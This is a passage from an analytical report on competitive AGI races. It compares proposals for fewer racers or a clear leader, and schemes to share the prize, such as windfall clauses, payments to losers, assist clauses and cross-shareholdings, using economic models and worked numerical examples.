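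## The case for fewer racers or one clear leader

Mutual restraint works only if every serious competitor takes part, so some writers would rather change who is in the race. Some want one careful competitor to get so far ahead that it can slow down before the end without being overtaken. Others want fewer labs, so that each is under less pressure to hurry. Both proposals leave the prize as it is, so the winner may still take everything.

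### Spending a lead on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the first argument in 2024. "Every month of lead will matter for safety too," he wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought the greatest danger was a tight race in which democracies and authoritarian states each rush to superintelligence for fear the other will get there first, and that a healthy lead would give the democracies a margin for error.

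Officials and lab leaders have mostly given other reasons for wanting to win. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, quotes the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". The paper also cites Altman and Amodei, who have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI first. These are reasons to be ahead, but Aschenbrenner's argument also requires the leader to slow down once ahead.

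In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead makes the leader safer when all capabilities are public. Its safety then equals its lead divided by enmity, up to full safety. But large leads are rare when there are many labs. If each lab's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the leader has a 25 per cent chance of being at least 0.5 ahead when there are two labs, but only a 3 per cent chance when there are five.

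A lead also shrinks while the leader waits. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh describe a pattern in which the leader races to a certain distance beyond safety research, then pauses until either safety research or its rival, which keeps racing, catches up. Suppose the leader pauses with a six-month lead, and safety research moves half as fast as a lab at full speed. The rival catches up in six months, and in that time safety research covers only the distance a lab covers in three. If the leader was further ahead of safety research than that when it paused, the rival catches up first.

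Nobody has measured how much a month of delay would improve safety. Gan sets up his model so that a 12-month pause cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent, but he took those figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which offered them as judgements. At the rate of learning these figures imply, six months of safety research reduces the danger at every later stage of development by about 40 per cent. Six weeks, the length of Anthropic's delay in 2026, reduces it by about 11 per cent.

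### Why more labs spend more on speed

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues make the case for fewer firms. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety delays its AGI but lowers the chance that it ends in catastrophe. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

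A simpler race with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Each of *n* equal labs puts a share *s* of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. A lab's chance of winning is its share of the total spent on speed. The chance that the winner causes a catastrophe is one in three if it spent everything on safety, and rises linearly with *s* to certainty if it spent nothing on safety. The winner gains 100 and the losers get nothing unless there is a catastrophe, in which case every lab loses 100.

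Suppose one lab raises its speed by 1 per cent. With two labs, its chance of winning rises by about 0.5 per cent, because the lab itself accounts for half the speed in the race. With ten labs, its chance rises by about 0.9 per cent. The loss of safety is the same in both cases, so labs in a crowded field choose more speed. In equilibrium

*s* = (*n* − 1) / (3*n* − 1)

| Labs | Resources spent on speed | Chance of catastrophe | Average value of winning |
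|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 47% | +7 |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| 5 | 29% | 52% | −5 |
| 10 | 31% | 54% | −8 |

With more than three labs, even the winner can expect to lose by reaching AGI. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms in their own model. A firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only if there are fewer firms than this number. When there are more, firms still race even though they expect to lose by achieving it.

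Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, explained why when UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, wrote about the paper. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". In the example, a lab in a five-way race has an expected payoff of −43. If it dropped out, the other four would still have a 52 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and its expected payoff would be −52. All five would be better off if nobody raced.

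Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, reaches a similar result by treating AGI as an investment that firms can postpone. Competition makes them deploy it early even when the risks give it a negative value. Tan proposes making firms liable for more of the damage, but does not propose changing the number of firms. He also finds that smaller disasters would not deter them as long as the winner takes all.

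The critical number depends on how dangerous AGI is and how much a firm would lose in a catastrophe. The table's figure of three comes from the invented odds, and nobody knows whether today's handful of leading labs is above or below the real critical number.

### Resources and mergers

The critical number also determines whether giving firms more resources makes AGI safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but that the effect on the risk of doom changes sign at the critical number. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because a firm can afford more safety work as well as more speed. In a crowded field they make it more dangerous, presumably because firms there are mainly trying to beat one another. (The example above can't show this, since only the shares matter in it.)

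A limit on computing power could therefore help in a crowded industry but do harm in a concentrated one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A merger does both, since it leaves fewer firms with more resources each. In the economists' model, this lowers the risk of doom whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number, because it reverses the fragmentation that raised the risk. Gan considers a different case, in which each added lab brings its own chips. In his calibrated examples, the total danger rises with the number of labs even where each races less hard.

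Armstrong and colleagues also recommended encouraging groups to merge, but in their model the effect on safety depends on which groups do. Suppose three labs have publicly known capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and enmity is 1. The leader's safety is 0.1. If the top two merge and keep the higher capability, the lead grows to 0.5 and safety rises with it. If the second and third merge and reach a combined capability of 0.9, the lead and the safety level both fall to zero. Reducing the number of racers can therefore leave the race without a clear leader.

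More labs are sometimes safer. When labs know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak lab is unlikely to beat many rivals. With µ = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the formula of Armstrong and colleagues gives a risk of about 2 per cent for two labs and 0.5 per cent for five. Competition can also make firms too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may rush to deploy AI when moving first is an advantage, but may also hold back to let rivals do the experimenting.

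A single lab wouldn't be safe just because it was alone, either. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh show that competing firms never stop earlier than a firm with no active rival would. Removing the rival can therefore make the remaining firm stop sooner, but the danger still builds up until it stops, and the firm weighs that danger only against its own profit.

### Commitment and a public competitor

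A lab may be able to slow its rivals by credibly promising to slow down itself. In the two-lab example, suppose one lab commits to spending 10 per cent of its resources on speed instead of 20. Its rival has less to fear and cuts its own share to about 15.5 per cent. The committed lab's chance of winning falls from 50 to 39 per cent, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 47 to 42 per cent, and both labs are better off. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that rivals should respond to a credible commitment by slowing down, and that everyone can gain.

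Gan's model is less encouraging. If one of *N* equal labs slows down slightly, the others also slow down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. Otherwise they speed up. With two labs, any prize is large enough, but the prize must be more than 3 times that amount with three labs and more than 15 times with five. Under these assumptions, restraint spreads more easily when there are fewer labs.

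Joint promises have so far not covered speed. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and does not limit the pace of development. Gan argues that it will not slow the race, because each lab still gains just as much from going faster.

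A government could also create a committed competitor. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can help in some circumstances. It might win the race itself, and UChicago Harris adds that it could encourage private labs to be more careful. The school says Switzerland is pursuing something similar.

But a public project also adds a racer. If a public lab that spends 10 per cent of its resources on speed joins the two private labs in the example, the private labs raise the share they spend on speed from 20 to 22 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe stays at about 47 per cent. A third private lab would have raised that chance to 50 per cent. If the government instead took over one of the two existing labs and ran it just as cautiously, the chance would fall to 42 per cent, as it does when a lab commits itself.

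### Who would control the winner

One objection to having a clear leader is that it might abuse its position. *Against racing to AGI* distinguishes five kinds of catastrophe: AI systems with the wrong goals take over, someone uses obedient AI to dominate everyone else, a state attacks to stop a rival from getting AGI, repeated disruption makes society collapse, or people gradually hand power to machines. A leader that uses its lead to work on alignment directly addresses only the first. If that work succeeds, it could even make domination easier, because the leader could rely on its AI to obey.

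Aschenbrenner answers that democracies should lead. This argument is more persuasive for a country than for a company, because voters cannot remove a company's head. It also does little to reassure a rival state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is particularly plausible if the leader cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others.

A leader could make itself less threatening by sharing some of its technology. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft paper named after the international nuclear agency, models a leader that does this in return for restraint on the most dangerous work. The bargain can hold even when the parties cannot verify compliance, though under some conditions it holds only if the lead is neither too small nor too large.

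### How rivals respond to a leader

*Information Hazards in AI Races* notes that a competitor that learns it is far behind may give up, which would help the leader slow down safely. But in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, falling behind was associated with less safe choices, so a visible lead might also make the trailing competitor more reckless. A state that expects the winner to dominate it has particularly strong reasons not to give up.

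A rival could steal the leader's work. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, only the top level protects against the best-resourced state attackers, and *Against racing to AGI* reports that AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3. A rival could also get part of the benefit without a break-in by training its own system on the answers of the leader's public models. Aschenbrenner also worried about theft and called for drastically better security at American labs. Without it, a rival might copy the leader's model while the leader paused to work on safety.

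Racers may also sabotage each other. In Root's model of the United States and China, both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. The prospect of preemptive strikes makes matters worse. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that an all-out race is itself a security risk for the United States, because each side would expect the first to reach AGI to keep an overwhelming advantage. They would rather make the country resilient enough to withstand a rival's progress.

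Some strategists want to use the threat of sabotage to deter everyone from building superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this idea deserves study, but that it could only delay superintelligence. Better algorithms and chips would eventually make large, easily targeted data centres unnecessary. If labs also became hard to hack, the only threat left would be a missile strike, which would risk nuclear escalation.

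### Whether a leader would slow down

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader always spends its lead on safety because it has no other use for it. A real lab could use the time to win customers or extend its lead. *Against racing to AGI* cites a discouraging precedent in which OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on superintelligence alignment, then reportedly broke the promise, and disbanded the team in 2024. OpenAI had close competitors at the time, so this doesn't show what a lab with a long lead would do. Anthropic's six-week delay in 2026 is some evidence that a lab would use a lead for safety, though Anthropic's lead was short at best.

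Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing to get a lead weakens the safety research the leader plans to do with the extra time. Much of that research consists of testing models for dangerous behaviour, and finding such behaviour is of little use to a lab that can't stop without falling behind. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to work with each generation of models. Supporters of racing reply that alignment researchers need the newest models, both to study and to use as assistants. This is a good reason to build those models, but it doesn't explain why the next generation should come sooner.

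Their wider argument uses a payoff matrix for two states. At first, each gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0, so each does better by racing whatever the other does. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the added danger, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a decisive lead may be out of reach. With these payoffs, if one state holds back, the other gains nothing by racing.

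Even in the revised matrix, a state never does worse by racing. It gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. The argument therefore depends on their further claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. If we take the numbers at face value, which they warn against, holding back gives the better expected result when it cuts the chance of the rival racing by more than a third, for example from 60 per cent to below 40.

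In 2025 they thought this was realistic because no true race had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and developers were publishing the weights of many advanced models. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes the related objection that describing AI as a contest for national survival helps bring that contest about. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race regardless. Aschenbrenner expected China to compete in earnest once its leaders understood what AGI could do, so the disagreement is largely about whether American restraint could dissuade them.

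## The case for sharing the prize, and what could undo it

If the danger comes from the gap between winning and losing, the most direct remedy is to narrow that gap. Proposals to do this differ in who gets the money, what recipients must do to get it, and whether anyone could make the winner pay.

### Money for outsiders

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known proposal. A company that signs the clause promises to donate part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. On the provisional scale, the share donated rises with the company's profits relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The company would donate nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world product, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world product, 20 per cent of those between 1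 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that. In one example, a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion, owes $488 billion, about 10 per cent of its profits. A company whose profits equalled half of world product would owe about 44 per cent of them.

The clause changes the size of the winner's prize. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the money to reduce inequality, keep society stable and help people who lose their jobs to automation. They also hoped that signing would strengthen the norm of developing AI for the common good. They did not present the clause as a way to slow a race, and rival labs would get none of the money.

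A donation to outsiders gives a rival little reason to slow down, because the loser still gets none of the prize. In the earlier example, two labs that know nothing about their capabilities, each with an existing business worth 100, compete for a prize of 1,000, and the risk of catastrophe is 45 per cent. If the winner gives half the prize to charity, it ends up with 600 and the loser with 100, and the risk falls only to 40 per cent. If the winner gives the same 500 to the loser, both end up with 600 and neither has any reason to skimp on safety. Giving the loser 300 would be enough to bring both labs to full safety, whereas a donation to charity would have to reach 900. Without the existing businesses, no donation to charity short of the whole prize would have any effect. Where labs pay for speed with money, as in patent races, a donation does slow them, but only as a tax would, by reducing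 what the winner keeps.

### When labs care where the money goes

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* reaches a more hopeful result by assuming that labs value the donation. It adds a clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities. The winner gives away a share *τ* (tau) of its prize. Each lab values a successful AI whose whole prize goes to good causes at *v*, on a scale where keeping the prize is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0. (The paper uses 1 − *v*, which it calls donation enmity.) If the AI works, the winner gets 1 − *τ* + *τv*, each loser gets (1 − *τ*)(1 − *e*) + *τv*, and the prize gap is

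*e*(1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τ* + *τv*)

If labs place no value on the donation (*v* = 0), the terms in *τ* cancel and the gap stays at *e*. If they value it as much as their own profit, the gap shrinks to *e*(1 − *τ*). The donation narrows the gap because the losers enjoy it as much as the winner does.

The paper's main example has two labs, with µ = 2 and *e* = 0.5. Without a clause, the risk of catastrophe is 23 per cent and each lab's expected payoff is 0.58. The table applies the paper's formulas to two possible pledges.

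| Value of the donation to labs (*v*) | Risk if labs pledge half | Expected payoff if labs pledge half | Risk if labs pledge everything | Expected payoff if labs pledge everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 0.29 | Not determined | 0 |
| 0.2 | 19% | 0.38 | 0% | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 13% | 0.67 | 0% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.77 | 0% | 1.00 |

Pledging everything makes labs perfectly safe even at *v* = 0.2, because winner and loser then get the same. But labs would not agree to it, since they would get 0.20 instead of the 0.58 they expect without a clause. They gain from the pledge only if *v* is above 0.58. With five labs, the race is so dangerous that a *v* of about 0.33 is enough. Labs would then sign even though they value a rival's win (0.5) more than the winnings going to good causes. The paper concludes that labs become more willing to sign as the race becomes more dangerous.

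Nobody has measured *v*, and it would be close to zero for a company that cares only about profit. The scale that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed would also have a limited effect. At *v* = 0.8, giving away 10 per cent of the prize lowers the risk from 23 to 21 per cent, and giving away 44 per cent lowers it to about 15 per cent.

To deal with holdouts, the paper suggests an assurance contract, which takes effect only if every competitor signs. This means no lab is bound by the clause while racing against one that hasn't signed, but any single lab can block the clause by refusing to sign.

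The paper also examines whether a leader would want to drop the clause once it knew it was ahead. Suppose the leader's margin would support a safety level of 0.6 and *v* is 0.7. Its best clause pledges 49 per cent, just enough to bring safety to 1, and raises its expected payoff from 0.60 to 0.85. Even pledging everything would give it 0.70, so it would still prefer that to having no clause.

The paper takes such results as evidence that labs would not back out of their pledges mid-race. By its own formulas, however, a leader that had pledged everything at *v* = 0.7 would keep its pledge only if its safety without the clause were below 0.7. In the two-lab example, this holds in about a third of races. In the rest, the leader is far enough ahead to be fairly safe without the clause and would rather keep its winnings.

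### Money for the loser

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also uses the term "windfall clause", but for a treaty that pays the second mover. Two states can each deploy an AGI worth *V* at a cost of *I*. It is safe with probability *π*, and otherwise each state loses *D*. If it is safe, the state that deployed second, or not at all, gets a share *S* of *V*. Going first is better than going second when

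(1 − 2*S*)*πV* > *I*

*D* does not appear because the loss is shared. For a state to wait until deployment benefits the two of them together, the second mover's share must be at least

*S* = (1 − *π*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*)

For example, let *π* = 0.8, *I* = 1 and *D* = 10. Deployment has a positive joint value only if *V* is above 6.25, but in a winner-take-all race each state wants to go first once *V* passes 1.25. Giving the second mover 40 per cent of the prize raises that second threshold to 6.25, so the two match. As *D* grows, the share needed to make them match approaches a half.

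If the prize is split exactly in half, neither state wants to go first, because the other would get the same benefit without paying *I*. This is the free-rider objection, that labs paid for losing will leave the work to others, as firms do in Doraszelski's patent races. *Strategic Preemption* replies that too much delay only postpones gains, while deploying too early could lose everything. That is a good answer if the main harm from delay is lost profit, but it is less convincing to someone who expects AGI to save many lives each year. Giving the loser somewhat less than half also leaves a reason to finish.

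Free riding could reduce safety work as well as speed. A lab entitled to a share of its rival's prize has a reason to help that rival avoid a catastrophe, but it might also dismiss its own safety team and wait for the money. A contract could make the payment conditional on continued safety work, if someone could check the quality of that work.

### New labs may join for a share

The 2021 windfall model has a fixed number of labs, but a prize for losing can attract more of them. In an example constructed for this report, each lab's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, a unit of effort costs 1, the prize is 1, and entering the race costs 0.1. The labs compete for part of the prize, *C*, and the rest is divided equally among all entrants. With *n* labs, total effort in equilibrium is *C*(*n* − 1)/*n*. After subtracting the cost of its effort, each lab gets *C*/*n*² from the contested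 part and (1 − *C*)/*n* from the shared part.

| Part of the prize that labs share equally | Total effort with three labs | Labs that enter | Total effort after entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 3 | 0.67 |
| A quarter | 0.50 | 4 | 0.56 |
| Half | 0.33 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Three quarters | 0.17 | 7 | 0.21 |

When labs share half the prize and five compete, each earns 0.12, enough to cover the cost of entry. With six, each would earn just under 0.10, which is too little, so the sixth stays out. Entry undoes only a fifth of the reduction in effort, so sharing still slows the race. But the extra labs could matter more than the extra effort, since Gan finds that total danger rises with the number of labs.

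The three original labs could keep newcomers out by reserving the shared half for themselves. A fourth lab could then earn only about 0.03, and total effort would stay at 0.33. But the newcomer would have no stake in anyone else's success, and the agreement would look much like a cartel.

### A prize for partial success

Another way to avoid paying idle labs is to reward an intermediate result. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, studied this in an all-pay contest, where losers do not get back what they spent. A team reaches AGI with probability

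*ax* / (*b* + *x* + *y*)

where *x* is its investment, *y* is its rival's, *a* is the highest chance its technology allows and *b* measures the difficulty of the research. AGI is worth 1 and each unit of investment costs *c*. The teams want the best possible chance of winning, as long as they don't expect to lose money.

Naudé and Dimitri prove that only the team with the highest value of *a*/*c* − *b* invests, provided that value is positive. It invests that amount and succeeds with probability *a* − *bc*. If several teams tie for the highest value, they can divide the same total investment in any way. With *a* = 0.4, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.1, the leading team invests 3 and has a 30 per cent chance of reaching AGI. A team maximizing profit would invest only 1, which might leave room for a weaker rival.

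Now add a second prize worth *α* for an advanced system that falls short of AGI. A team wins it with probability *dx*/(*b* + *x* + *y*). The leading team's investment rises to

(*a* + *αd*)/*c* − *b*

With *α* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.5, it invests 4 instead of 3, and its chance of reaching AGI rises from 30 to 32 per cent. (Naudé and Dimitri's formula for the new chance would give 40 per cent, because it counts the value of the second prize as part of the probability of winning the first.)

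This kind of second prize encourages investment, whereas a payment for losing discourages it. It makes partial success more valuable, but a team has to invest to win it, and both teams can win one. Naudé and Dimitri recommend it anyway, to improve the quality of research and limit the race to teams that can afford the higher investment. They suggest that governments offer it by buying AI systems that meet safety conditions. Their model doesn't measure safety, so it cannot show that higher investment would make AGI safer. Any safety benefit would have to come from the conditions attached to the prize. They also accept that a greater chance of AGI makes public control more urgent.

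They also propose a tax on AGI that is higher for systems that are less friendly to humanity. In the example, a rate of 75 per cent or more would stop all investment. Unlike a simple division of profits, such a tax would make the winner's payoff depend on safety. But the government would have to measure friendliness, and it could not collect the tax after a catastrophe.

### Shares in each other, and agreements between states

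Cross-shareholdings would divide the prize among existing labs without encouraging new ones to enter. If two labs each owned a quarter of the other, the winner of a prize of 100 would keep 75 and the loser would get 25. The gap between winning and losing would shrink from 100 to 50, but the total prize would stay the same. As shown earlier, this division halves the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' simplest case.

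Google, which owns DeepMind, has held a stake in Anthropic since 2023, and this is a partial example of sharing the prize. Google gains something if Anthropic wins, but Anthropic gets nothing if Google wins, so only Google has a financial reason to race less hard. A winner could also weaken its rival's stake by issuing new shares or by moving its best technology to another company. And a minority stake gives the loser money but little say over how the winner uses AGI.

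That last problem is worse between states, because much of what they want cannot be divided. If a prize of 100 consists of 40 in economic gains and 60 in military advantage, and a treaty splits the economic gains equally, the winner has 80 and the loser 20. In the RAND model described earlier, if a cautious country has a 30 per cent chance of winning against a rival that accelerates, the treaty reduces the gain from accelerating from 20 to 12. Mutual caution is stable if the added danger lowers each country's expected payoff by more than 12. If the reduction is smaller, even an equal split of all the economic gains is not enough.

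O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that international payments under their clause might make states less hostile as they compete for the benefits of AI. The bargain in *IAEA Solution* goes further by sharing the technology itself. *Strategic Preemption* adds a reason to combine sharing with verification. A state that learns its rival is about to deploy AGI may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. So although verification could calm the early part of the race, it could make the end more dangerous unless the loser expects a tolerable outcome.

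### Stopping to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that came close to building AGI first, if that project was "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

An assist clause removes a close competitor near the end of the race, which gives the leader more time for safety. It does not change the size or division of the prize. The lab that steps aside gives up its chance of winning, and nothing in the Charter required the leader to compensate it.

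In an invented example, the second lab has a 30 per cent chance of winning if it keeps racing, and the race carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. The lab can therefore expect 24 per cent of the prize. If it helps the leader instead, the risk falls to 5 per cent, but it can expect none of the prize. The leader would have to offer it about 25 per cent of the prize to make helping worthwhile. A profit-sharing agreement could therefore make an assist clause a reasonable bargain for the second lab rather than a sacrifice.

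The promise was also vague. OpenAI would decide whether a rival's values were acceptable, and it left the details to agreements with each project, so a rival could not safely slow down on the assumption that OpenAI would stop competing.

Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI issued in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, but the company's policy agenda that month described the new principles as the guide to its work (OpenAI, 2026). In November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI may never have formally withdrawn its promise to step aside, but a competitor would be unwise to rely on it.

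### A fund that labs pay for by cooperating

Most of these schemes need someone to enforce them. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes one that tries to avoid coercion. An independent matchmaker would arrange deals in which labs share chips, data and compatible discoveries. It would charge a fee on each deal and spend the money on alignment research. Labs would join voluntarily because a deal through the matchmaker would cost less than one they arranged themselves. A lab that bypassed the matchmaker would lose access to future deals.

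The scheme makes both labs' projects more valuable and uses part of the gain to make AGI safer. It does not divide the winner's prize. Cooperation also brings AGI sooner, so Kapelko sets the fee equal to the harm from the lost time, which is what economists call a Pigouvian tax. If a deal multiplies the two labs' combined value by *k*, the fee is

*λ*e^(−*λT*) × *D* × 2(*k* − 1)/*μ*

Here *λ* is the rate at which research makes AGI safe, *T* is the time left for research, *D* is the cost of a catastrophe and *μ* is the growth rate of the labs' value.

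Kapelko thinks labs would gain far more from a deal than any reasonable fee, but that depends on how much a catastrophe would cost. Suppose *λ* is 0.1 a year, *T* is 5 years, *μ* is 0.3 a year and the two labs are worth 100 each. A deal that adds 5 per cent gains them 10 in total. If the cost of a catastrophe, *D*, is 200, the fee is about 4. If *D* is 1,000, the fee is about 20, which is more than the gain, so no lab would take part. By this formula, the scheme fails once a catastrophe costs more than about two and a half times the labs' combined value, however productive the deal. The catastrophes that worry people most would cost far more than that.

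The research must also improve safety without speeding up AGI. Kapelko proves that if too much of it also makes models more capable, the scheme fails no matter how many deals are added. In a stricter version of the model, if any of the research makes models more capable, expanding the scheme far enough does harm. The proposed remedy is to fund only projects whose results have a low measured correlation with general capability, but there is no agreed way to judge this for some kinds of research.

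Under those conditions, the proof shows that the incentive to deploy AGI at an expected loss disappears in finite time, provided the second mover gets some share of the prize. If the second mover gets nothing, the incentive remains as long as there is any chance of a catastrophe. The matchmaker does not provide this share, so it has to come from somewhere else.

### Whether the winner would pay

A lab that has built AGI no longer needs its rivals to slow down, so it has little reason to keep a promise to pay them. *Safe Transformative AI* acknowledges that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings. Its results on credibility cover only labs that quit before the race ends.

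If labs doubt that the winner will share the prize, they have less incentive to be careful during the race. Suppose two labs promise the loser 25 out of 100. In Armstrong and colleagues' case without information, with µ = 1, this lowers the risk from 50 to 25 per cent if both labs are sure the winner will pay. If they think there is only a 50 per cent chance of payment, the expected division is 87.5/12.5 and the risk falls only to 42 per cent, about a third of the reduction they would get with full trust.

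Even an ordinary court might do little to enforce a windfall clause. *the windfall clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, concludes that a company about to earn a windfall would probably find it cheaper to break the contract than to honour it. A judge might consider the future profits too speculative and award little. Courts will not order a company to carry out a promise for which it received nothing in return, and they may strike out a clause that sets very high damages. The company could also sell its technology to a buyer who never signed. The paper suggests letting a panel of experts estimate the damages, or promising shares instead of cash, because a court is more likely to order a company to hand over something unique. It also recommends that a barrister check the analysis.

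O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American law lets directors sign a pledge to share a windfall, because courts judge a donation by its expected cost at the time. In their example, a company with a 1 per cent chance of a windfall takes on an expected cost of $649 million, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. At a 50 per cent chance, the same calculation gives about $32 billion, so the argument is weakest for the labs that most expect to build AGI.

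OpenAI's history shows that promises can also disappear before anyone wins. In 2019 it capped investors' returns in its new for-profit arm, at 100 times their investment for the first backers. Any excess would go to the nonprofit that controlled it. This was a kind of windfall clause, though it offered rivals nothing. OpenAI gave up the cap in its 2025 restructuring. Altman said the cap had made sense when one lab seemed likely to dominate, but not with many strong competitors. The nonprofit kept control of the company, but according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website run by critics, all but two of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board.

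OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once contained another promise that depended on AGI, a clause that would have excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence. The clause was no longer in effect by April 2026, when Willison (2026) traced its history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. General statements of purpose are easier to keep but give rivals less to rely on. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promising to benefit humanity, but none of the quoted statements names an amount or a recipient.

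Labs could rely less on the winner's word by handing something over before the race ends, such as shares or money held in escrow by an independent party. *Strategic Preemption* proposes that a lab place a deposit in escrow and forfeit it if it deploys AGI without an independent safety certificate. A similar account could hold payments for the loser. But a lab can deposit only what it has today, and the prize may be worth many times more.

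Competition law could block the schemes that would slow the race most. *England & Wales & Windfalls* concludes that a windfall clause might breach national competition law. Paying a rival to compete less hard is more likely to be illegal than donating to charity. In 2013 the US Supreme Court allowed the authorities to challenge payments from drug companies to rivals that agreed to delay selling cheaper copies. A government could exempt agreements between AI labs, but it would then have to judge whether the labs were slowing down for safety or to keep prices high.

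## Whether the prize or the shared danger drives the speed

Sharing the prize can slow a race only if the labs are hurrying to win the prize. They may also hurry because they want the benefits of AGI sooner, or because most of the danger they create falls on others. Paying the losers removes neither reason. Gan built his model to separate these motives.

### What a month of delay is worth

The model covers a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it outperforms human scientists in every field. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months. Progress accelerates, so the second half of the rise in capability happens in the last three months. Gan assumes that this half carries three quarters of the danger.

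Three labs each choose a fixed share of their chips to use for capability research. Safety research always gets 5 per cent, and customers get the rest. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the cumulative hazard over the period. Gan's figure for this probability at full speed is 75 per cent, which corresponds to an *H* of 1.39.

A month of delay adds safety knowledge but also prolongs exposure to models already in use. Gan calls the net reduction in *H* the value of a month, *V*. When labs use half their chips for research, the extra safety knowledge lowers *H* by about 0.108 and the exposure raises it by about 0.026, so *V* is roughly 0.083, or 8.3 per cent. If all three labs took a month longer, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 per cent. *V* is lower when labs are already going slowly, because safety research has by then removed much of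 the danger.

### When a racing lab stops speeding up

Suppose each of three labs has a business worth 100 that only a catastrophe would destroy, and the winner also gets a prize of 300. The industry is worth 600 in total, so the prize's share of it, *π*, is 0.5. Ignoring the risk of catastrophe, each lab in an even race can expect 200.

If one lab arrives a month earlier, its chance of winning rises from 33.3 to 35 per cent at Gan's contest sensitivity, *κ* = 0.075. This adds 5 to its expected payoff, or 2.5 per cent. Gan's discount rate is 0.25 per cent a month, so receiving the payoff a month sooner is worth another 0.25 per cent. In total the lab gains 2.75 per cent by hurrying. Hurrying also adds *V*/3 to the danger, a third of what all three labs would add by hurrying together. The lab therefore keeps speeding up until *V*/3 reaches 2.75 per cent, when *V* is 8.25 per cent.

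For *N* equal labs and a discount rate *r*, the stopping point is

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

The first term is *Nr* instead of *r* because each lab ignores the danger to its rivals. With three labs, it equals 0.75 per cent. The second term is the contest's contribution, 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 per cent. Gan rounds the total to 8.3 per cent.

A common rule would set the same research share for every lab, so none could get ahead of the others. A rule designed to maximize the labs' joint payoff would take into account the danger to all of the labs, and would let them speed up only until *V* reached *r*, or 0.25 per cent. This is not necessarily best for society, because the rule leaves out what customers gain from better AI and what the public would lose in a catastrophe.

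| | *V* at the stopping point | Chips used for research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing labs that count all the danger they add | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Labs whose speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Labs under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

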